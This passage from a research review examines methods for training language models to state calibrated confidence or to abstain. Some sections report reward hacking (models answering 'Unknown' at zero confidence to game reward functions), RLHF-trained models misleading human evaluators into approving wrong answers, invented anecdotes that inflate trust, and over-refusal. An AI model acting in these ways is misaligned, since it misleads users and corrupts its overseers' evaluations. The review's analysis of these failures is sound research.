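For the Llama3-70B base model, training lost almost as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones. The untrained model had correctly answered 46.9% of the questions it later declined, so training lost about 15 right answers and avoided about 17 wrong ones per 100 questions asked. This overstates the benefit, because it counts the untrained model's own non-answers as wrong. The untrained model gave about 13 non-answers per 100 questions, and if the trained model declined all of the same questions, it avoided only four or five actual wrong answers.

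The table gives a fairer comparison because it counts non-answers separately, but it also includes changes on the questions that the speakers still answered. After training, Llama3-70B base gave 12 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones. This may be because its training pairs reflected Mistral-7B's mistakes instead of its own. Llama3-8B chat gave 5 fewer right answers and about as many wrong ones as before. According to the paper, LACIE improved accuracy for the Llama chat models, but accuracy fell for both in the paper's own figures.

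### Truthfulness on questions that invite mistakes

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the Mistral-7B base model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. One judge model scores each answer for truthfulness and another for informativeness. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score almost perfectly on truthfulness but close to zero on informativeness.

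LACIE training raised truthfulness from 0.27 to 0.55 and lowered informativeness from 0.99 to 0.90. Training on correctness alone gave 0.39 and 0.97.

Abstention can explain only part of this gain, because truthfulness rose by 28 points while informativeness fell by nine. If the scores are shares of answers that passed each test, 55% of the LACIE speaker's answers were truthful and 10% were uninformative, so at least 45% were both truthful and informative. For the untrained speaker, that share was at most 27%. However, the judges are language models and may have rated some misconceptions as truthful because the speaker hedged them. Human ratings of the same answers would show how often that happened.

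### When is it better not to answer?

Whether an exchange of right answers for wrong ones is worthwhile depends on what each outcome is worth to the reader. Give a right answer a value of 1, a wrong answer a value of $-\lambda$ and no answer a value of $r$. If the speaker has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is better on average when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda+r}{1+\lambda}$$

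If silence has no value ($r=0$) and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good ($\lambda=1$), the speaker should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the threshold rises to 90%. Silence can also do harm, for example when someone has to make a decision immediately. With $\lambda=1$ and $r=-0.2$, the threshold falls to 40%.

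Whether LACIE's overall exchange is a gain depends on the same values. With $r=0$, training makes Mistral-7B base more useful to readers if a wrong answer does at least 0.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. For Llama3-70B base, the threshold is about 1.5. A quiz player who gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer would do better with the trained Mistral-7B but the untrained Llama3-70B. This calculation assumes that the player uses every answer, however confidently it is worded, so it leaves out any benefit from better hedging.

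### Offering likely answers instead

A speaker that abstains has to apply the same threshold for every reader, although mistakes may have very different consequences for different readers. Band and colleagues argue that even abstentions are suboptimal, because they leave out which answers are plausible and how likely each one is. In their example, when a diagnosis is uncertain, the model gives the doctor a 60% chance of Condition A and lists B and C as other possibilities.

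A reader with $\lambda=1$ gains 0.2 on average by acting on the 60% diagnosis, while a reader with $\lambda=9$ loses 3. If the speaker states the probability, the first reader can use the diagnosis and the second can order another test. If the speaker says nothing, the first reader loses a useful answer. If it names Condition A without expressing doubt, the second reader may act on it and be worse off. The alternatives are also useful because they give the doctor something to test for if Condition A is wrong.

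This argument assumes that readers pay attention to the probability. Mistral-7B would have been right on about a third of the questions it declined. With $\lambda=1$, a reader who acted on all of those guesses, however doubtfully they were worded, would lose about a third of a point per question compared with getting no answer. Abstaining protects that reader, but it also withholds guesses that would help someone able to check them.

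### Rewarding abstention directly

LACIE increased abstention as a side effect, but other researchers have deliberately trained models to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this might be necessary because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This scoring makes both $\lambda$ and $r$ zero in the formula above, so the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is better than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

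In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each test question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With this penalty, the formula gives a threshold of exactly $t$. They call a model *behaviourally calibrated* if, at every target, it answers only when its chance of being right is above that target. They acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" still ignores how serious an error is and how much doubt the model expresses.

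*TruthRL* (2025) tests similar scoring as a training reward. When a wrong answer and an abstention earned the same reward, abstention quickly fell to almost zero. When a wrong answer earned −1 and an abstention 0, the model kept abstaining on some questions.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives an abstention the same reward as a right answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, abstained on 55.2% of questions from PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5% from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% before training to 40.2% on PopQA, and by 11.5 points to 60.9% on GPQA.

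If the untrained model answered nearly every PopQA question, the trained model gave about 4 fewer right answers and about 51 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Declining the same number of questions at random would have removed 12 right answers and 43 wrong ones. The trained model therefore chose well which questions to decline, but the result also looks good because the untrained model gave so many wrong answers.

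The formula gives a different threshold for each of these rewards:

| Reward | Right | Wrong | No answer | Answer when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy scoring | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Kalai and colleagues, target $t$ | 1 | $-t/(1-t)$ | 0 | $t$ |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

No strategy scores higher under the last reward than declining every question. Qwen3-8B still attempted 45% of PopQA, so something else must have kept it from always declining, perhaps a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a smaller reward for abstaining, declining every question would no longer be optimal. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss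 of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Letting the user set the threshold

Each fixed reward trains the model for one threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model to follow any threshold stated in the prompt. They chose a random threshold for each training example and used Kalai and colleagues' scoring as the reward. The model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even when the threshold was zero.

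Wu and colleagues then trained the model to state its confidence and had it abstain whenever that confidence was below a target. With the target set at 50%, they measured the share of questions on which it either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, this share was 78% for their trained 4-billion-parameter model and 72% for GPT-5. The small model would have scored about 61% by refusing every question, so choosing which ones to answer improved its result.

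The researchers also claim that the skill transfers from mathematics to factual questions. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, training raised the same measure from 14% to 54%. But the trained model could answer only 6% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 94% by refusing them all. Training made it better at identifying questions it couldn't answer, but it still gave wrong answers to nearly half of all the questions.

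*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure of the first method to its training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and the other four are abstentions. Abstentions earn 0, while wrong answers earn −1 with a target of 50% and −9 with a target of 90%. After the division, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get +1 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

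He and colleagues removed the division. The penalty could then become large enough at high targets to make training unstable, so they multiplied all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$. This doesn't change the threshold, because it scales every outcome equally. They raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training, which kept the differences between targets large at first and made the later updates more stable.

With this method, raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-4B's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. In a closer test on competition mathematics, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones, and at low targets the number of right answers hardly changed.

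Obscure facts were again much harder. On a verified version of SimpleQA, accuracy on the answered questions fell short of the target by an average of 38 points, even though the targets averaged only 45%. A model with 30 billion parameters did little better, falling short by 37 points. On HotpotQA, whose questions were part of the training mix, both models fell short by about one point.

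## Is a listener needed, or is it enough to train stated confidence?

A model can state its confidence instead of declining to answer when that confidence falls below a target. Readers can then set their own targets. Training a model to state its confidence requires no listener. The model writes an answer and a number, such as "Ouagadougou, 60%", and the reward depends only on the number and whether the answer is right.

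### Scoring the number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. If $q$ is the stated probability and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

At a stated confidence of 60%, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one −0.36. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

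$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated number is the true probability. The first grows with $p$, so the speaker also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward, $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence as a probability. The model writes its answer first, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed, so the model can raise its reward only by changing its stated confidence.

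A paragraph needs more than one number. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, train a model to put a score after every sentence. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference documents and gives it a factuality score $f_i$ between 0 and 1. With $c_i$ as the stated confidence, the reward for a text of $n$ sentences is

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{f_i\log c_i+(1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

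The constants $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale. A sentence can be partly true, but the reader can't tell from a single score which part is doubtful.

### Results without a listener

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. They also trained a version on mathematics. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained the Rewarding Doubt model shown here only on TriviaQA. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, and Rewarding Doubt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training.

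| Method and test | Comparison model (accuracy / ECE / AUROC) | Trained on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 |
| RLCR, six other datasets | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |
| RLCR, mathematics | 72.9% / 0.26 / 0.47 | 72.7% / 0.10 / 0.67 |
| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA | 63.1% / 0.35 / 0.59 | 63.1% / 0.02 / 0.86 |
| Rewarding Doubt, MedQA | 50.7% / 0.45 / 0.51 | 51.6% / 0.11 / 0.66 |
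| Rewarding Doubt, CommonsenseQA | 68.6% / 0.28 / 0.54 | 71.6% / 0.29 / 0.64 |

On familiar questions, both methods nearly eliminate calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. But the correctness-only model is a weak comparison for RLCR. On HotpotQA, its ECE is exactly 1 minus its accuracy and its AUROC is 0.50, as they would be if it always claimed 100% confidence. A stronger comparison is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, not much worse than RLCR's. RLCR was clearly better at separating right from wrong answers on the unfamiliar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.58, and it doesn't need a second large model.

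RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to just 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, so most of the improvement comes from the reward.

For LoVEC, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It on descriptions of people, places and things that users had mentioned to chatbots. They compared the trained models mainly with LUQ, a method that samples several responses and measures how well they agree. On biographies, which were not in the training data, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning had a calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.30 for LUQ. Its scores also had a slightly higher rank correlation with factuality, 0.69 compared with 0.64. In a speed test with Gemma, LoVEC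 was 20 times as fast because it generated each text only once.

On the dataset that supplied LoVEC's training data, the untrained Llama model had a calibration error of 0.06, lower than the trained model's 0.08. But its confidence scores had a rank correlation with factuality of only 0.09, compared with 0.63 after training. Like Listener A in the opening section, the untrained model was well calibrated but gave almost no help in finding errors.

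Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that LACIE has an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA, well behind their own method, Rewarding Doubt. They copied LACIE's figures from its paper, where they were based on what a Mistral-7B listener believed after reading a response with the answer hidden. Rewarding Doubt's figures are instead based on the confidence number the speaker wrote. LACIE's ECE also weights all groups of answers equally, and the two papers use different rules for marking answers right. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would serve a reader better.

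### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

A reward for confidence can favor wrong answers when the model is free to change its answer. Under the Brier score alone, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average, even if the model states 60%, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns a perfect 0 if the model states 0%. Rewarding Doubt avoids this by fixing the answer before the model states its confidence, and RLCR avoids it by rewarding correctness enough.

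*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, published in July 2026, tests how often models exploit such rewards. The researchers trained three small models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, to produce an answer and a confidence number together. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 3B. Its two columns of average rewards are calculated from the formulas, assuming that the model states its true chance of being right. A wrong answer with confidence close to zero earns about 0 under every reward in the table.

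| Reward | Average reward, 40% chance of being right | Average reward, 60% chance | Accuracy on modified HotpotQA, easy / hard | Accuracy on DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 0.60 | 62.7% / 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Log only | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | −0.27 | −0.07 | 20.2% / 2.0% | 0.0% |
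| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.08 | 0.12 | 53.0% / 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 63.2% / 20.3% | 51.1% |

When the average reward for answering a question is negative, the model scores higher by giving up. With correctness plus log, this happens when the chance of being right is below about 65%. With a doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 50%. The trained models broadly followed these incentives. They lost the largest share of their accuracy on hard questions, and some ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the original HotpotQA, where the model always had the relevant paragraphs, the same two rewards lowered accuracy by only about one point, so a developer who tested only on easy questions could miss the problem.

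The log reward can be made safe by shrinking it to about a fifth of its size and keeping the stated confidence slightly above zero. In the experiments, this version matched correctness-only training on accuracy. LoVEC's log reward has the same weakness in principle, since a model could write obviously false sentences and give them zero confidence. Zhang and colleagues added rewards for informativeness and format, and they report that the trained models' texts stayed about as long and as accurate as before.

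The comparison also connects RLCR to the abstention scoring of Kalai and colleagues, which deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer at a target of $t$. Suppose a model states confidence $q$ and answers at every target below $q$. Averaging its scores over all targets, with weight $2(1-t)$ on each, gives

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2,\qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2$$

for right and wrong answers respectively. These are exactly RLCR's rewards. A single stated number can therefore serve readers with many different targets, and RLCR gives more weight to those willing to accept some risk.

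A proof that a reward can't be exploited doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. One reward in the comparison, a hybrid of Brier and log scores, meets all the paper's conditions, but the model trained on it got 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53.1% when training rewarded only correctness. The proof describes the best possible strategy, which a small model may not find.

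### When the number and the reader's belief come apart

If a reader takes the stated number at face value, "60%" gives them a confidence of 0.60, so a Brier or log score is the same whether it uses the speaker's number or the reader's belief. The surrogate reader in linguistic calibration comes close to this, because it imitates a model that was told to believe the text. Band and colleagues' speaker could therefore have learned much of what it did by having its percentages scored directly. However, the reader can also answer questions about any claim in a paragraph and reward the speaker for naming plausible alternatives.

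Training on a listener's response differs from training stated confidence when other parts of the answer affect what the reader believes. A reward based only on the stated number doesn't change if the speaker adds "definitely", adopts a confident tone or supplies irrelevant detail, or if the reader skips the number.

Suppose a speaker writes, "Ouagadougou. I lived there for two years and still miss the night market. I'm 60% sure." Across many such answers, it is right 60% of the time, so the number is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the anecdote alone would induce a confidence of 0.90, as in the opening example. One simple model of a reader who uses both cues averages their log odds:

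$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}=w\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}+(1-w)\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}$$

Here $c$ is the reader's confidence and $w$ is the weight on the stated number. The weights below are hypothetical.

| Weight on the number | Reader's confidence | Average Brier penalty for the stated number | Average Brier penalty for the reader's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (number only) | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 (both equally) | 0.79 | 0.240 | 0.275 |
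| 0 (anecdote only) | 0.90 | 0.240 | 0.330 |

A reader who acts only when at least 75% sure would wrongly act in the last two cases. Training on the stated number can't correct this, because that number is already right. Training on the reader's belief can, but the speaker may learn to do it by stating a false number. With equal weights, it could keep the anecdote and write "I'm 20% sure", which brings the reader's confidence to exactly 0.60. It could also drop the anecdote and write a figure near 50%, if a bare answer induces 0.70 as in the opening example. Both versions get the best possible listener reward, but someone who took the first literally would put far too little trust in the answer.

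Scoring the number and the reader's belief separately would address both problems, because each score measures what the other leaves out. The score for the number would penalise the 20% figure, so the speaker would score better by removing the anecdote instead.

### Could hedges replace the numbers?

Many people would find "probably" more natural than "60%". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* cites research suggesting that people struggle to reason accurately with numerical probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prefer numbers because software can easily read them and apply a threshold. A reader could also apply a threshold to a hedge if it always stood for about the same confidence.

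Liu and Cohan found that the phrases models use to express confidence shift in meaning from one dataset to another. The order of the phrases seemed more stable, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When sentences without a hedge were counted as one of the phrases, the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When they were removed, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it held steady for Qwen3-1.7B. A reader could therefore learn little from whether a model wrote "perhaps" or "it is likely".

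The confidence behind a phrase also tended to rise with the model's accuracy on the dataset, with a correlation of 0.60 or higher for eight models. "Perhaps" therefore stands for more confidence on easy material than on hard material, and a reader new to a subject may not know whether the material is easy or hard. Telling models in the prompt that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty made the phrases less distinct. For Llama3.1-8B, the relative spread in confidence between phrases fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

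The calibration of numerical confidence doesn't always carry over to new datasets either. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other datasets, and Rewarding Doubt didn't improve ECE on CommonsenseQA. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Liu and Cohan, because they tested models without special training and compared hedges with internal confidence instead of with the truth. But numbers are easier to correct than hedges. A developer can adjust the stated percentages to match the share of right answers on a new subject. To do the same for "perhaps", the developer would first have to decide what readers take it to mean.

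### Rewriting the hedges afterwards

A developer can also leave the speaker untrained and fix its wording afterwards, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* does. Three small language models rated how confident sentences containing each hedging phrase sounded, and the system stores the average and spread of those ratings for each phrase. To hedge a new answer, it looks for phrases whose average and spread are similar to those of its calibrated confidence estimate. Prompting models to hedge worked less well. Giving the rewriting model the target confidence without suggested phrases preserved the content but followed the target less closely.

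The researchers tested five open models on three question datasets. The best estimates came from sampling 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. Using these estimates, rewriting cut calibration error by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 and 45% on TruthfulQA. When they calibrated the system on MMLU and applied it to the other two datasets, the reductions were 31% and 34%.

The same three models rated the phrases and judged the rewritten answers, so, as with LACIE, the result could partly reflect how these models interpret text. The researchers checked the phrase ratings against human ratings from Tao and colleagues, but didn't test the rewritten answers on people.

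They also report improvements of up to 66% in "faithfulness", which measures how surprised readers would be to learn whether an answer was right. The penalty is large when readers agree that an answer expresses high confidence and it turns out to be wrong, but it shrinks toward zero as readers disagree more about what the wording means. A system could therefore improve its score by choosing ambiguous phrases. The fall in calibration error suggests that ambiguity doesn't explain the whole gain, but faithfulness alone would be a risky training reward.

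Rewriting could complement training on stated confidence. A model trained with RLCR could estimate its confidence in one attempt instead of 20, and the rewriter could put that estimate into words. But adding "probably" to the Ouagadougou answer would not remove the false memory, so someone would still need to check how readers respond to the full text.

### Which approach has the better case?

Stated confidence is easier to check. Anyone with the right answers can count how often claims marked 60% are true, whereas the probability an answer induces depends on the reader. Training stated confidence also avoids having to build a listener and the risk that the speaker will exploit that listener's mistakes. It doesn't always take less compute, though. Each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one graphics processor, while LACIE needed at most 250 training steps on stored pairs.

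The argument for a listener is that the wording around a stated confidence also affects how much people trust an answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, long explanations produced unearned trust, which a listener can detect if it reacts as people do, but a score for the stated number can't. For short answers with a prominent percentage, training stated confidence is the better starting point, because there is little else for a listener to judge. In advice or explanations several paragraphs long, the surrounding text has more chance to outweigh the number, and most readers would not want a percentage after every sentence.

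How much a listener adds depends on how people weigh a stated confidence number against the words around it. The main texts of the papers on RLCR, Rewarding Doubt, LoVEC and hedge rewriting contain no tests with human readers that compare these methods with listener training. The human trials of LACIE and linguistic calibration didn't include a speaker trained only to state calibrated confidence.

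A direct test could start from one model and train four versions on the same questions. One would learn from correctness alone, one from RLCR's reward, one from a listener's belief, and one from both the stated number and the listener's belief. Participants would estimate how likely each answer was to be right, then accept or reject it. They would not be told to ignore what they already know. Researchers would count the models' refusals to answer separately, so that a version couldn't appear to communicate better by answering fewer questions.

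Detecting a 10-point difference in the acceptance gap between two versions would take roughly 1,600 decisions per version, half on right answers and half on wrong ones. This assumes independent decisions and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Each person would judge many answers, so the decisions would not be fully independent and the trial would have to be larger.

A smaller experiment that needs no training could come first. Researchers could show people the same claim with "I'm 60% sure" and vary only whether that statement follows a bare answer, a dry explanation or a vivid anecdote. If people's confidence in the claim stays near 60% in all three cases, training stated confidence is probably enough for answers of this kind. If it rises towards 90% after the anecdote, calibrated numbers alone will leave readers overconfident.

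## Can training on a listener produce misleading answers?

Training on a listener's reaction can make answers more or less misleading, depending on the reward. Suppose a speaker has an answer with a 40% chance of being right and can word it confidently or hedge it. The listener accepts the confident wording 90% of the time and the hedged wording 20%. An *acceptance-only reward* gives the speaker a point whenever the listener accepts the answer. A *matched reward* gives a point when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

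| Wording | Acceptance-only reward | Matched reward |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 |
| Hedged | 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56 |

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the listener accepts it with probability $a$, the average rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{accept}}]=a,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{match}}]=pa+(1-p)(1-a)=(1-p)+(2p-1)\,a$$

The first rises with $a$ whatever the value of $p$, so the speaker does best by sounding sure, even when the answer is certainly wrong. The second rises with $a$ only when $p$ is above 50%. When $p$ is 40%, raising acceptance by 10 percentage points lowers the second by 0.02.

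The calculation assumes that acceptance depends only on the wording, but a listener may be able to check answers. If it accepts 90% of confident right answers and 30% of confident wrong ones, a speaker that improves its accuracy from 40% to 60% raises its acceptance-only reward from 0.54 to 0.66. The reward then encourages accuracy, but it still never encourages hedging.

LACIE and linguistic calibration use versions of the matched reward. Ordinary RLHF is closer to the acceptance-only reward, because people give high ratings to answers that look right.

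### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how training a model on human feedback affects people's judgment. In one task, Llama-2-7B answered two-option questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choices. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots.

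In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because a pilot study showed that people usually judge programs by trying a few simple tests.

For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each output. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and counted an output as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident it was right.

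| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. The error rate rose for 71–90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so a few gullible ones can't explain it either. The evaluators also tried at least as hard after training, using the full three minutes on the stories both times and spending slightly longer on the programs.

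Wen and colleagues also trained models on a ground-truth reward, which gave credit only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the 250 questions again. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than before. Evaluators of the programs became more confident and better calibrated. On the stories, evaluators often chose "not sure" because this training hadn't improved the explanations. A matched reward might improve them by also giving credit for making right answers convincing, but the study didn't include one.

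### The dispute over these results

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that bugs in the training code may account for much of the effect. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The speaker usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, so training could only improve how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

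They then gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the speaker reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the missing text, but the original decline may have come from the older model or the lack of written reasoning.

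Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long text either. However, their paper doesn't mention that the stories were shortened, and it presents the training as standard practice.

The critique doesn't overturn the human results. Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with people. A model with 72% accuracy is still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has measured whether readers accept those wrong answers more readily after training. On the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain the model to see how much this affected the results. They consider the general risk plausible but think the reported effects are too large.

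The original experiment most clearly shows how RLHF behaves when the reward model can't check the answer. LACIE's listener can't check it either, since it sees neither the answer nor any source. The matched reward avoids the same outcome because answers are checked against the answer key.

### Invented details and faulty answer keys

The answer key doesn't cover everything in a response, so the matched reward can encourage invented details, such as the backstories that LACIE-trained speakers still give. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, raising the listener's chance of accepting it from 70% to 90% raises the average matched reward from 0.62 to 0.74. If falsely claiming to have lived in Ouagadougou has that effect, training will make such claims more common.

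A defender could reply that readers don't end up misled about the capital. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the same anecdote lowers the average reward from 0.46 to 0.42. A well-trained speaker would therefore use anecdotes only for answers it was fairly sure of, and they would become an odd way of expressing confidence. The log reward discourages the anecdote even when the answer has an 80% chance of being right. In that case, the average reward is −0.545 for an anecdote that induces a confidence of 0.90, −0.526 for a bare answer that induces 0.70, and −0.500 for "I'm 80% sure" if the reader takes it literally.

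This reply works only for the question asked. A reader who believes the anecdote also believes that the speaker knows the city, and may then trust its advice about where to stay. Training pairs that penalise false backstories, an idea from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, would address this directly. A fact-checker that scores each sentence, as in LoVEC, would too, provided that it either has something to check a personal memory against or treats all such memories as false.

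Another objection is that answer keys contain mistakes, and the speaker learns those mistakes as confidence. The damage depends on the kind of mistake. If a key mislabels a random share $e$ of responses, an answer with a true probability $p$ of being right appears right with probability

$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)$$

If a random 10% of labels are wrong, answers that are right 95% of the time appear right 86% of the time, and the log reward trains the speaker to make the listener 86% confident in them. Answers that are right 5% of the time appear right 14% of the time. Random errors therefore pull confidence towards 50% but rarely produce a confident falsehood. LACIE's exact matching mainly errs by marking right answers wrong when their phrasing isn't on the list of accepted answers, so it trains the speaker to express too much doubt.

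Systematic errors in the answer key are worse. If the key contains a popular misconception, training rewards the speaker for confidently stating it instead of the true answer. More training data with the same error won't fix this, and a test that uses the same key will wrongly show good calibration.

In the programming experiment, the training reward used an incomplete test of correctness and no listener, yet evaluators approved many more wrong programs after training. When Wen and colleagues replaced the two easiest tests with the full set, much of that increase disappeared. The quality of the correctness labels can therefore matter even when the model isn't trained to persuade. Developers could look for systematic errors by having experts recheck a random sample of the trained speaker's most confident answers, including those the key marks as right.

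### A true answer that leaves a false belief

The matched reward scores only the question asked, even with a perfect answer key. A *misleading answer* leaves the listener with a less accurate belief than the speaker could have given, and it can do so even if every sentence in it is true.

Suppose a laptop costs $900 and its battery lasts three hours. A customer asks whether it costs less than $1,000. Before reading the reply, the customer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the price is below $1,000 and a 0.5 probability that the battery life is long. The table shows how three true replies might change these beliefs. The figures are invented, and the second reply assumes that travellers like the laptop because it is light.

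| Reply | Belief that it costs under $1,000 | Belief that the battery lasts long | Log reward for the price question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's $900." | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| "Yes, it's $900, and people who travel a lot love it." | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| "Yes, it's $900, but the battery lasts only three hours." | 0.98 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

All three replies receive almost the highest possible reward, because the listener is right about the price each time. The second leaves the customer much more wrong about the battery than before, and the third corrects the belief. Since the rewards barely differ, a small side effect can determine which reply becomes more common. A penalty on length would favour the first reply, and a bonus for sales would probably favour the second.

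A customer who reasons like the pragmatic listener in the RSA example might take silence about the battery as a warning. That inference works only if the customer expects the speaker to mention a short battery life, and few people would expect that in an answer about price.

### Scoring several beliefs at once

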